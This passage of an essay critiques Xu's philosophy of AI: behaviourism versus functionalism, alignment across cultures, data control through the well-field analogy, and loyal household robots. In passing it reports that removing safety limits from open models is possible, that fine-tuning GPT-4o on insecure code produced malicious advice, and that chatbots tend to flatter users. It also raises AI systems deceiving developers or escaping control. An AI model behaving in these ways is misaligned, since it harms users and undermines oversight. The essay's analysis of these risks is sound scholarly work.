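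In the 1950s Noam Chomsky objected that this scheme could not explain language. Xu illustrates the point with the "slender gold" calligraphy of Huizong, a Song dynasty emperor. A trainer might teach an animal to press a button marked "slender gold" whenever it saw the script. A calligrapher who sees the same script may think that Huizong was a fine artist and a terrible ruler, that this piece could be the work of Zhangzong, a later Jin dynasty emperor who imitated him, or that Wang Xizhi's style is nicer. One stimulus can lead to many responses, and only what is already in the calligrapher's mind can explain them. For example, someone who had never heard of Zhangzong's imitations would not suspect that he wrote the piece.

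Xu then argues that deep learning repeats Skinner's procedure in digital form. He counts adjusting the weights after an error as the "punishment" and a correct output as the occasion for a "reward". He thinks language models are the behaviourists' reply to Chomsky. If stimulus and response work only in a laboratory, engineers can turn the world into a laboratory by feeding the internet into the machine. Pre-training does this without anyone having to describe how an individual mind works.

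He doesn't think the reply succeeds. A model may learn to connect Huizong with Zhangzong if enough web pages mention both, but a calligrapher can make the connection after reading about it once. People take an interest in single cases that have no statistical weight. The internet also leaves out small languages, obscure disciplines and most of what has happened in individual lives. Language models are also expensive to train and run. Xu cites more than 10,000 graphics processors for training GPT-3 and about $700,000 a day for running ChatGPT. (He also cites 570 terabytes of training text, probably a slip for the 570 gigabytes of filtered web text in OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3.) For these reasons, he wants researchers to abandon language models.

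### Functionalism and LeCun's six modules

Xu's alternative is functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other mental states. A functionalist has to explain what each part inside the black box does for the others. Memory matters most to Xu. A system that stores particular episodes has a history, and it can give more weight to some sources than to others. That would explain how one report from a trusted teacher can change a person's mind when a hundred remarks from strangers have not. He says language models learn from text whose sources have been removed.

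Xu leaves aside the standard objections to functionalism, including Searle's argument that manipulating symbols isn't understanding. He says he only needs to show that functionalism does better than behaviourism. That is reasonable for his purpose, but Searle's argument would apply to Xu's preferred systems as much as to ChatGPT.

His main example of functionalist engineering is the work of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and has since left to found his own company. LeCun is also a critic of language models. In Xu's summary, his proposed architecture has six modules:

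- A perception module estimates the current state of the world, attending only to what the task requires.
- A world model fills in what perception has missed and predicts several ways in which things might develop.
- A cost module calculates how much harm an action would do to the system, now and later.
- An actor module plans actions that keep the cost low.
- A short-term memory keeps track of the perceived and predicted states and their costs.
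- A configurator coordinates the other five.

LeCun's world model uses a method called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). It hides part of an image or video and trains the system to predict the hidden part from the rest, in a compressed form that leaves out fine detail. Xu compares this to Husserl's observation that people who see one side of a thing already anticipate the others, as when they see a woman from behind and imagine her face.

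Xu argues, however, that JEPA deals mainly with what a system sees, while many of the beliefs that people need to correct, such as racial prejudices, are abstract and expressed in words. LeCun's design also has no separate module for long-term memory, though Xu thinks the configurator and the cost module presuppose one. He would therefore supplement the design with NARS, Pei Wang's reasoning system, which can lower its confidence in a belief when it meets a counterexample.

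Xu misreads the design's cost module as a sign that LeCun wants to save computing resources. In Meta's description, the module calculates a single number for the agent's "discomfort", such as damage to its body, and the agent acts to keep that number low. Such an agent is rather like Skinner's rat, because it learns to avoid discomfort.

### Is training a network behaviourism?

Correcting a prediction error is not the same as giving a reward. Suppose a language model reads "drink" and gives "tea" a probability of 0.2, "water" 0.3 and "rice" 0.5, and the next word in the text is "tea". The ideal probabilities would have been 1, 0 and 0. Standard training subtracts the ideal from the actual ones, which gives an error for each word:

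tea: 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

water: 0.3 − 0 = +0.3

rice: 0.5 − 0 = +0.5

The algorithm then works out how much each weight in the network contributed to these errors and changes it accordingly, so that "tea" becomes more likely and the other two less so. The network gets the right answer and a separate correction for every weight, whereas a rat that gets a shock learns only that what it did was wrong. A closer parallel in psychology is the rule Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 to explain how animals learn to associate a signal with food. In their rule, learning depends on the gap between what the animal expects and what it gets. But this is closer to Pavlov than to Skinner, and it explains behavior by expectations, which are internal to the animal.

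Skinner's kind of reward does appear at a later stage of training. To train its R1 model, released in January 2025, DeepSeek had the model attempt mathematics and programming problems and rewarded correct answers. Xu's paper on DeepSeek doesn't discuss this training, although it fits his analogy much better than backpropagation does. But it doesn't help his conclusion, because DeepSeek reported that under these rewards the model learned to write out long chains of intermediate steps and revisit its mistakes.

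We can't tell what is inside a system just from how it was trained. Psychologists who rejected behaviourism trained rats in mazes and learned a good deal about the animals' inner maps and expectations. Behaviourism is a view about how to describe a mind, so an engineer can train a system with rewards without being a behaviourist, and the system can still have the inner states that functionalists look for.

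Researchers can test whether a network has such states. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the next move in the board game Othello. They gave it only lists of moves, with no rules and no picture of the board. They found that they could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to suit the altered board. Functionalism describes this kind of inner state, one that comes from past inputs and guides what the system does next. The experiment shows that training a network to predict can produce functional states that nobody designed, though results from one board game don't show that language models have beliefs.

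LeCun's architecture, Xu's own example, is also built from neural networks that engineers train with backpropagation, and Xu notes that JEPA learns through something like pre-training. If this architecture can still be functionalist, then deep learning isn't behaviourist as such. Xu can object to the design of language models because they lack useful parts, above all a long-term memory. But engineers could meet that objection by adding the parts.

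### Memory and ability

Xu bases his claim about memory on a February 2024 report that ChatGPT could handle only about 4,000 characters at a time. He says such a system could not read a long novel and still remember the first hundred pages. The figure was out of date when he used it. Also in February 2024, Google announced a model that could take in up to a million tokens, enough for *War and Peace*. DeepSeek's V3 could take in 128,000, and several developers now offer models that can take in a million. ChatGPT can also draw on a user's earlier conversations.

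A language model can hold a novel in its context without learning from it. The usual method is to give the model the old text again, which leaves its weights unchanged. A person is slightly changed by reading a novel and doesn't need to keep the text at hand afterwards. Xu's demand for a system with a history of its own therefore still has some merit, but the inability to follow a long book is no longer a reason to abandon language models.

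A recent mathematical result also counts against Xu's picture of a machine that can only reflect human intelligence, and against his prediction that the technology would hold science back. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that, among a given number of points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. An average of what people had written about the problem would hardly have produced that proof. Xu's concern about faces still applies, since establishing that the proof was right took nine people who could vouch for it.

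A proof in geometry doesn't show that a system can handle everyday tasks. Xu could also reply that he wants a machine that thinks as people do, learning from a few cases and revising its beliefs, and that the disproof doesn't count against that aim. But he also makes a claim about the route to AGI, which is a matter of what a system can do, and language models can do much more than either of the systems he recommends.

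Xu also has a practical argument that doesn't depend on behaviourism. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, so he thinks it unwise for China to compete by building ever larger models. He and Chen had already complained that Chinese investment was going into chips while research on AI architecture was underfunded. A system that needed far less computing power would be worth having even if language models could reach general intelligence. Xu suggests that LeCun's architecture and NARS could save resources, but he gives no comparison in which either does a language model's work with fewer resources.

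## What does he say about alignment and the control of data?

Alignment means making an AI system act as the people it serves intend and in keeping with their values. It is the main subject of the 2025 paper in which Xu accuses language models of behaviourism. (Fudan's copy has the issue and page numbers, issue 3, pages 108 to 119, but no journal title.)

Xu starts from a 2018 definition by Jan Leike and colleagues, who asked how to build agents that behave as their user intends. He thinks this definition may be adequate for a program that plays games, but in ordinary life, people with very different values use the same system. If a devout grandmother and her atheist grandson both ask a chatbot how to arrange a funeral, engineers have no single "human intention" to aim at.

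### Zhou and Qin

Xu sees two ways of dealing with this disagreement and names them after ancient Chinese states. Under the Zhou kings, local lords ran their own territories. The Qin, who unified China in 221 BC, ruled from the centre and imposed uniform standards.

DeepSeek takes the "Zhou" route. It publishes its models, so anyone can download one, run it locally and train it further on their own material. A monastery, for example, could give a model its own values. But users can also remove the safety limits, and Xu warns that attackers could force such a model to produce harmful content. OpenAI takes the "Qin" route with ChatGPT, keeping the model to itself and deciding for everyone what it may say. This makes the model harder for outsiders to tamper with, but Xu objects that the developer imposes one crude set of values on all its users and suppresses cultural diversity.

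His worry about local training is sound, and it applies even to users who don't intend to damage the model's values. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers used a service that let OpenAI's customers retrain its closed models, so the two routes overlap more than Xu suggests.

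The Zhou label is also too generous to DeepSeek. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's own chatbot declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. Users who download the model can change that, and in February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer such questions.

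Xu wants a system that preserves cultural diversity, as the Zhou route does, and keeps out extremely harmful ideas, as the Qin route does. His list of harmful ideas includes terrorism and xenophobia, but also separatism and "subversion". Chinese courts have jailed peaceful critics of the government for subversion, so users disagree about the list itself, and Xu doesn't say who should draw it up.

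He describes the goal as an Aristotelian mean, which a practically wise person finds by judging how far to go in each situation, not by picking a fixed midpoint. Xu thinks language models are bad at this because pre-training mixes together words from countless situations, and because the internet rewards extreme opinions. He cites a study by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who paid people to stay off Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections and found that their political views became less polarised. The study is about people who use Facebook, and it doesn't show whether a model trained on polarised text becomes polarised too. Such text contains both extremes, and developers train the model further before releasing it.

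### Prejudgment and prejudice

Xu distinguishes prejudgment (前见) from prejudice (偏见) to say what an aligned system should keep and what it should drop. A prejudgment is a quick, rough classification of something unfamiliar, made to save effort. It becomes a prejudice if the person keeps it in the face of striking counterexamples. In the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, the general Zhang Fei takes the strategist Kongming for a country nobody until a single victory changes his mind. By Xu's definition, Zhang Fei had only a prejudgment, which would have become a prejudice if he had gone on sneering after the victory.

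Xu takes the idea of a good prejudgment from Hans-Georg Gadamer, a German philosopher of interpretation. Gadamer's word, *Vorurteil*, is the ordinary German for "prejudice". He defended prejudgments by arguing that everyone comes to a text with expectations, and that these make understanding possible. A reader assumes that the text makes sense as a whole, guesses at its meaning, and revises the guess when a later passage doesn't fit.

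Xu cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who studies mental shortcuts, as evidence that rough labels can work well. In Gigerenzer's best-known example, German and American students had to say whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. All of the Germans answered correctly, compared with about 62% of the Americans. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego and picked the city they knew. The Americans had heard of both, so they couldn't use this shortcut. Xu adds an evolutionary reason. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar estimated that people can keep track of about 150 acquaintances, and Xu infers that they need labels to deal with everyone else.

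The shortcut works for cities because big cities tend to be famous. Skin colour or an accent may be no guide to a stranger's honesty, and the harm from a wrong guess falls mostly on the stranger. Gigerenzer's result shows that a crude label can be accurate, but that isn't enough to support Xu's claim that prejudgments about people are adaptive.

A larger problem is that Xu's definition relies on counterexamples, which claims about values don't have. A courier who stops to chat is a counterexample to "Couriers are always in a hurry," but no observation of how women live can contradict "A woman ought to marry." The definition therefore can't classify many of the beliefs over which cultures disagree, including the one he used to test DeepSeek.

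### Three conversations with chatbots

In that test, on 6 March 2025, Xu posed as an unmarried woman, no longer young by Chinese standards, who earned 20,000 yuan a month, owned her home, loved dogs and music and was in no hurry to marry. He asked whether she should marry soon, as her parents wished. DeepSeek advised her to put herself first and keep her options open, adding that her present way of life was right if she woke up looking forward to the day.

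Xu found this typical of Western liberalism, since it left out any duty to raise children or continue the community. He concluded that liberal opinions dominate Chinese online writing about marriage, that Confucian ones have almost disappeared, and that DeepSeek is limited by its training text.

One answer can't support all that. Xu had described a contented woman, and chatbots tend to agree with the people they talk to. They also choose their words partly at random, and DeepSeek's later training may have shaped the advice as much as the internet did. To find the cause, he could have asked the question a hundred times and then changed one detail at a time, for example by making the woman lonely or having her say that she took her duties to her parents seriously.

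It is also unclear whether the answer was misaligned. Xu started by defining alignment as a system doing what its user intends, and the user was the daughter. Yet he judged the answer by what her parents and community might want. That may be a better standard, but he would have to argue for it.

His other main example is the novelist Liu Qing's description of "a cluster" (簇) of village girls standing on some steps, which uses a measure word that Chinese speakers don't normally use for people. Xu told ChatGPT that the word conveyed how close the girls were to one another. ChatGPT replied that he couldn't generalise, since cultures differ in how much personal space people expect. When he tried DeepSeek on 27 February 2025, it explained that the word originally described plants growing close together, and so lent the girls some of the plants' liveliness. Xu blames ChatGPT's reply on a rule against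 cultural bias so strict that the system couldn't distinguish an appreciation of Chinese writing from a slur.

However, the ChatGPT reply was already in his 2023 book, so he compared systems about two years apart. DeepSeek may have done better because it was newer, because it was trained on more Chinese text, or both. Its single answer is still enough to show that a language model could explain this metaphor.

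DeepSeek did worse in a third test, which was to continue a story set at the end of the Han dynasty. It turned members of a vulnerable group into villains to make the plot more frightening, and dropped the idea only after Xu objected. ChatGPT avoided the problem in its first draft. Xu doesn't count DeepSeek's correction as its own, because a human user had to prompt it. But Zhang Fei also needed prompting, since it took a victory to change his mind. The more important difference is again memory, since Zhang Fei, unlike DeepSeek, would have learned something lasting from the experience.

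### How far alignment training carries over

Xu thinks these failures have a common cause. Pre-training separates words from the situations in which they were used, and developers then remove prejudice with general rules about which expressions are suspect. He mentions the Kenyan workers who labelled offensive text for OpenAI through a contractor. He thinks no amount of this labelling can produce alignment, because the model has no process of its own for forming a prejudgment and then revising it.

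He supports this with a 2022 study by Kankan Zhou and colleagues, which found that models for matching pictures with captions often selected a stereotypical caption over one that fit the picture. Those models were much weaker than the ones Xu was writing about in 2025.

Training a model on one kind of case can improve its behaviour in another, which we wouldn't expect if alignment were only a list of forbidden expressions. Kutasov and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although the training had been about other people's choices. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act and why also helped. When the researchers trained directly on cases like those in the test, the scores improved but the results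 of separate audits didn't.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, however, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Xu is right that alignment is unreliable and that drilling a model on particular cases is a poor way to align it. His claim that language models can't be aligned in principle is much harder to defend, since teaching models the reasons behind good conduct sometimes carried over to new situations. Neither source includes a test of whether a model can respect one culture without violating values that others share. Xu hasn't shown that NARS or LeCun's architecture can do this either, and he says it remains to be seen whether LeCun's design can achieve alignment.

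### Nine plots of land

In *How to Digitalize Confucianism on a Planetary Scale*, his Berggruen prize essay, Xu also applies the contrast between Zhou and Qin to the question of who may collect data. Fudan gives the essay a different title, probably because of its closing words about "digital life on a planetary scale", but the Berggruen Institute's profile of Xu lists no other essay.

Xu had already combined Confucianism with AI in *How Could Chinese Thinking Modes Integrate into Contemporary Western Epistemology?* (2022), where he proposed an algorithmic version of the "rectification of names", the Confucian doctrine that people and things should live up to what they are called.

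The essay begins with Immanuel Kant's view that lasting peace depends on states having the right kind of constitution. Xu replies that the Peace of Westphalia came about in 1648 because the warring powers had fought to a balance, though few of them were remotely liberal. He thinks the digital age needs a similar balance of power over data, which a few large companies now control.

His model for restoring it is the well-field system, which Confucians admired as the way the Zhou had taxed farmland. The lord divided a square of land into nine equal plots, in a pattern like the character 井 ("well"). Eight families each farmed one outer plot and kept its harvest. They farmed the central plot together, and its harvest went to the lord as tax. In return, he provided security and other services.

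If each plot yields 90 sacks of grain, the lord gets 90 of the 810 sacks, or one ninth. If a drought halves every harvest, he gets 45 of 405, still one ninth. The tax rises and falls with the harvest, and nobody has to measure the families' fields or record their income. Xu says this meant the Zhou did not need a large bureaucracy, and he regards it as an early form of small dataism.

The system depends on two assumptions, both of which Xu states. Neighbouring plots must do well or badly together, and the families must work as hard on the lord's plot as on their own. He expects kinship and mutual benefit to ensure the second. If they don't, the central plot might yield 45 sacks while the others yield 90 each, and the tax would fall to 45 of 765 sacks, or about 6%. A lord who sees only the 45 sacks can't tell whether laziness or drought is to blame. To find out, he has to check the other eight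 plots, which the system was meant to make unnecessary. Historians also dispute whether the system ever worked this neatly, since the classic description comes from the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who lived centuries after it supposedly began.

Xu applies the principle even to data that could benefit people. In the eleventh century the chancellor Wang Anshi introduced government loans for farmers, which were partly compulsory and drove many of them into debt. Xu says the Confucian critics of the scheme would have objected even to finding out who needed a loan, because a virtuous official resists collecting economic data about people. But compulsion and interest can explain the debts without any fault in the data, and an official who refuses on principle to collect such data can't find out which villages need grain.

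### Loyal robots

Xu's modern counterpart to the well-field is a household robot that cooks, looks after the sick and keeps what it learns inside the home. He argues that a system designed for "normal users" would miss a rare dialect, an odd arrangement of furniture or a resident's unusual illness. The robot would be loyal to its master, much like a family member, and would help families gain the resources to stand up to the big companies. He compares it to R2-D2 and C-3PO, the robots that help Han Solo and his friends against the Empire in *Star Wars*.

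It is doubtful that household data would be enough to train such a robot. For technical support, Xu points to expert systems (an old form of rule-based AI, which he admits is weak at learning), NARS and LeCun's I-JEPA, which learns from images. I-JEPA needs few labelled images, but it still trains on more than a million unlabelled ones. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same line of research, describes a model trained on over a million hours of internet video. Because of that earlier training, about 62 hours of recordings from robots were enough for the model to control robot arms that picked up and moved objects in unfamiliar laboratories.

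Xu treats where a robot keeps a family's data and how it was trained as one issue, but they are separable. A robot trained on much of the internet can still keep the family's data at home, just as a downloaded DeepSeek model can run without a connection. That would protect the family's privacy, which is a large part of what he wants, without requiring a new kind of AI. It would do less for cultural diversity, because the robot would still reflect its makers' assumptions.

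Loyalty is a more serious problem. Xu wants the robot to put its master's guidance and interests first, but he does not say what it should do if the master wants to cheat a neighbour or mistreat a relative in its care. In the 2025 paper he worries that users of open models will remove the safety limits. A robot that obeys its master above all has the same weakness, and it can also act physically.

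He expects the large number of families to keep any one of them from becoming too powerful, but his account of Chinese history gives reason to doubt this. Following the sociologist Dingxin Zhao, he says that China moved from Zhou to Qin government largely because the local states armed against one another and needed more and more tax, and therefore more data, to pay for it. Families that compete through their robots could end up the same way, and richer families would start with better robots.

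Xu prefers this plan to the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. He calls the law Kantian because it protects personal data as a non-physical possession and because it respects each member state's sovereignty by having a company active in several states deal mainly with the regulator where it has its main base. He complains that applying the law is slow, expensive and bureaucratic, and gives the example of the $886.6 million fine that Luxembourg's regulator imposed on Amazon in 2021. A court there didn't rule on Amazon's challenge until March 2025, which supports his complaint about delay. He also says the law only restrains companies and gives developers no positive guidance. But it does require organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to build privacy into their products, which is close to small dataism. It also exempts what people do purely within their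 own households, so it would hardly burden a family whose robot kept all its data at home.

Xu concedes that laws like the GDPR can supplement his approach and are worth having until small-data AI exists. It doesn't yet exist in the form he describes, so this concession matters more than his prediction that it will make the GDPR obsolete.

### Killer robots and the Red Queen

Two years before the essay, Xu had used C-3PO as an example of how films mislead the public in *The Deviation of Hermeneutics* (August 2022), a paper on science-fiction films available on Fudan University's website. He argues that these films create needless hope and fear about AI by presenting it as a humanlike robot, an all-knowing tyrant, or a friend who talks and sympathises with ease.

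The needless hope was largely about conversation. Xu wrote that existing technology could hardly produce anything like the talking program in the film *Her*, which chats freely in many styles of English. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later. He also said that a machine that recognises happiness in a face isn't happy itself, and fluent chatbots don't refute that.

He addresses the fear of AI tyrants by discussing two fictional computers, the murderous Red Queen in the *Resident Evil* films and VIKI in *I, Robot*, which decides to sacrifice some people to save the rest. He replies that fast calculation isn't knowledge. VIKI divides the world's resources by the number of people without accounting for the fact that people also produce things. He also thinks AI can't exceed the present limit of human wisdom and answer every question flawlessly. That is probably true, but a system could do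 great harm without flawless answers.

He also thinks the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, is too worried. He says commanders would still choose where a drone flies and what kinds of target it may attack, and that its main targets would be tanks and radar stations. But the campaign objects to a machine deciding, after those choices, whether a particular vehicle or person fits the description, and Xu's reply still leaves that decision to the machine.

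In the same paper he says that nobody currently needs to worry about the ethics of a system like the Red Queen, and that he can't imagine any organisation wanting to develop a weapon wholly outside human control. The second point addresses only deliberate loss of control, but engineers could also build a system that they wrongly expect to control.

The 2025 paper opens with the remark that almost nobody wants AI to escape its users' control and harm them. Xu then turns to disagreements over values and to the misuse of open models. He doesn't discuss whether a capable system might deceive its developers or pursue aims of its own, and he doesn't estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

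Xia (2025), another Chinese philosopher who rejects behaviourist approaches to alignment, does address that risk. *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that engineers can't capture human values in code and that machines would have to develop values through their own dealings with the world. Xia warns that these values might be hostile to people and threaten human survival, and proposes that humans and machines aim for a "symbiosis" of values. Xu wants machines to have their own history and revise their beliefs in light of it, but he doesn't explain what would keep such a machine loyal if its experience gave it reasons not to be.
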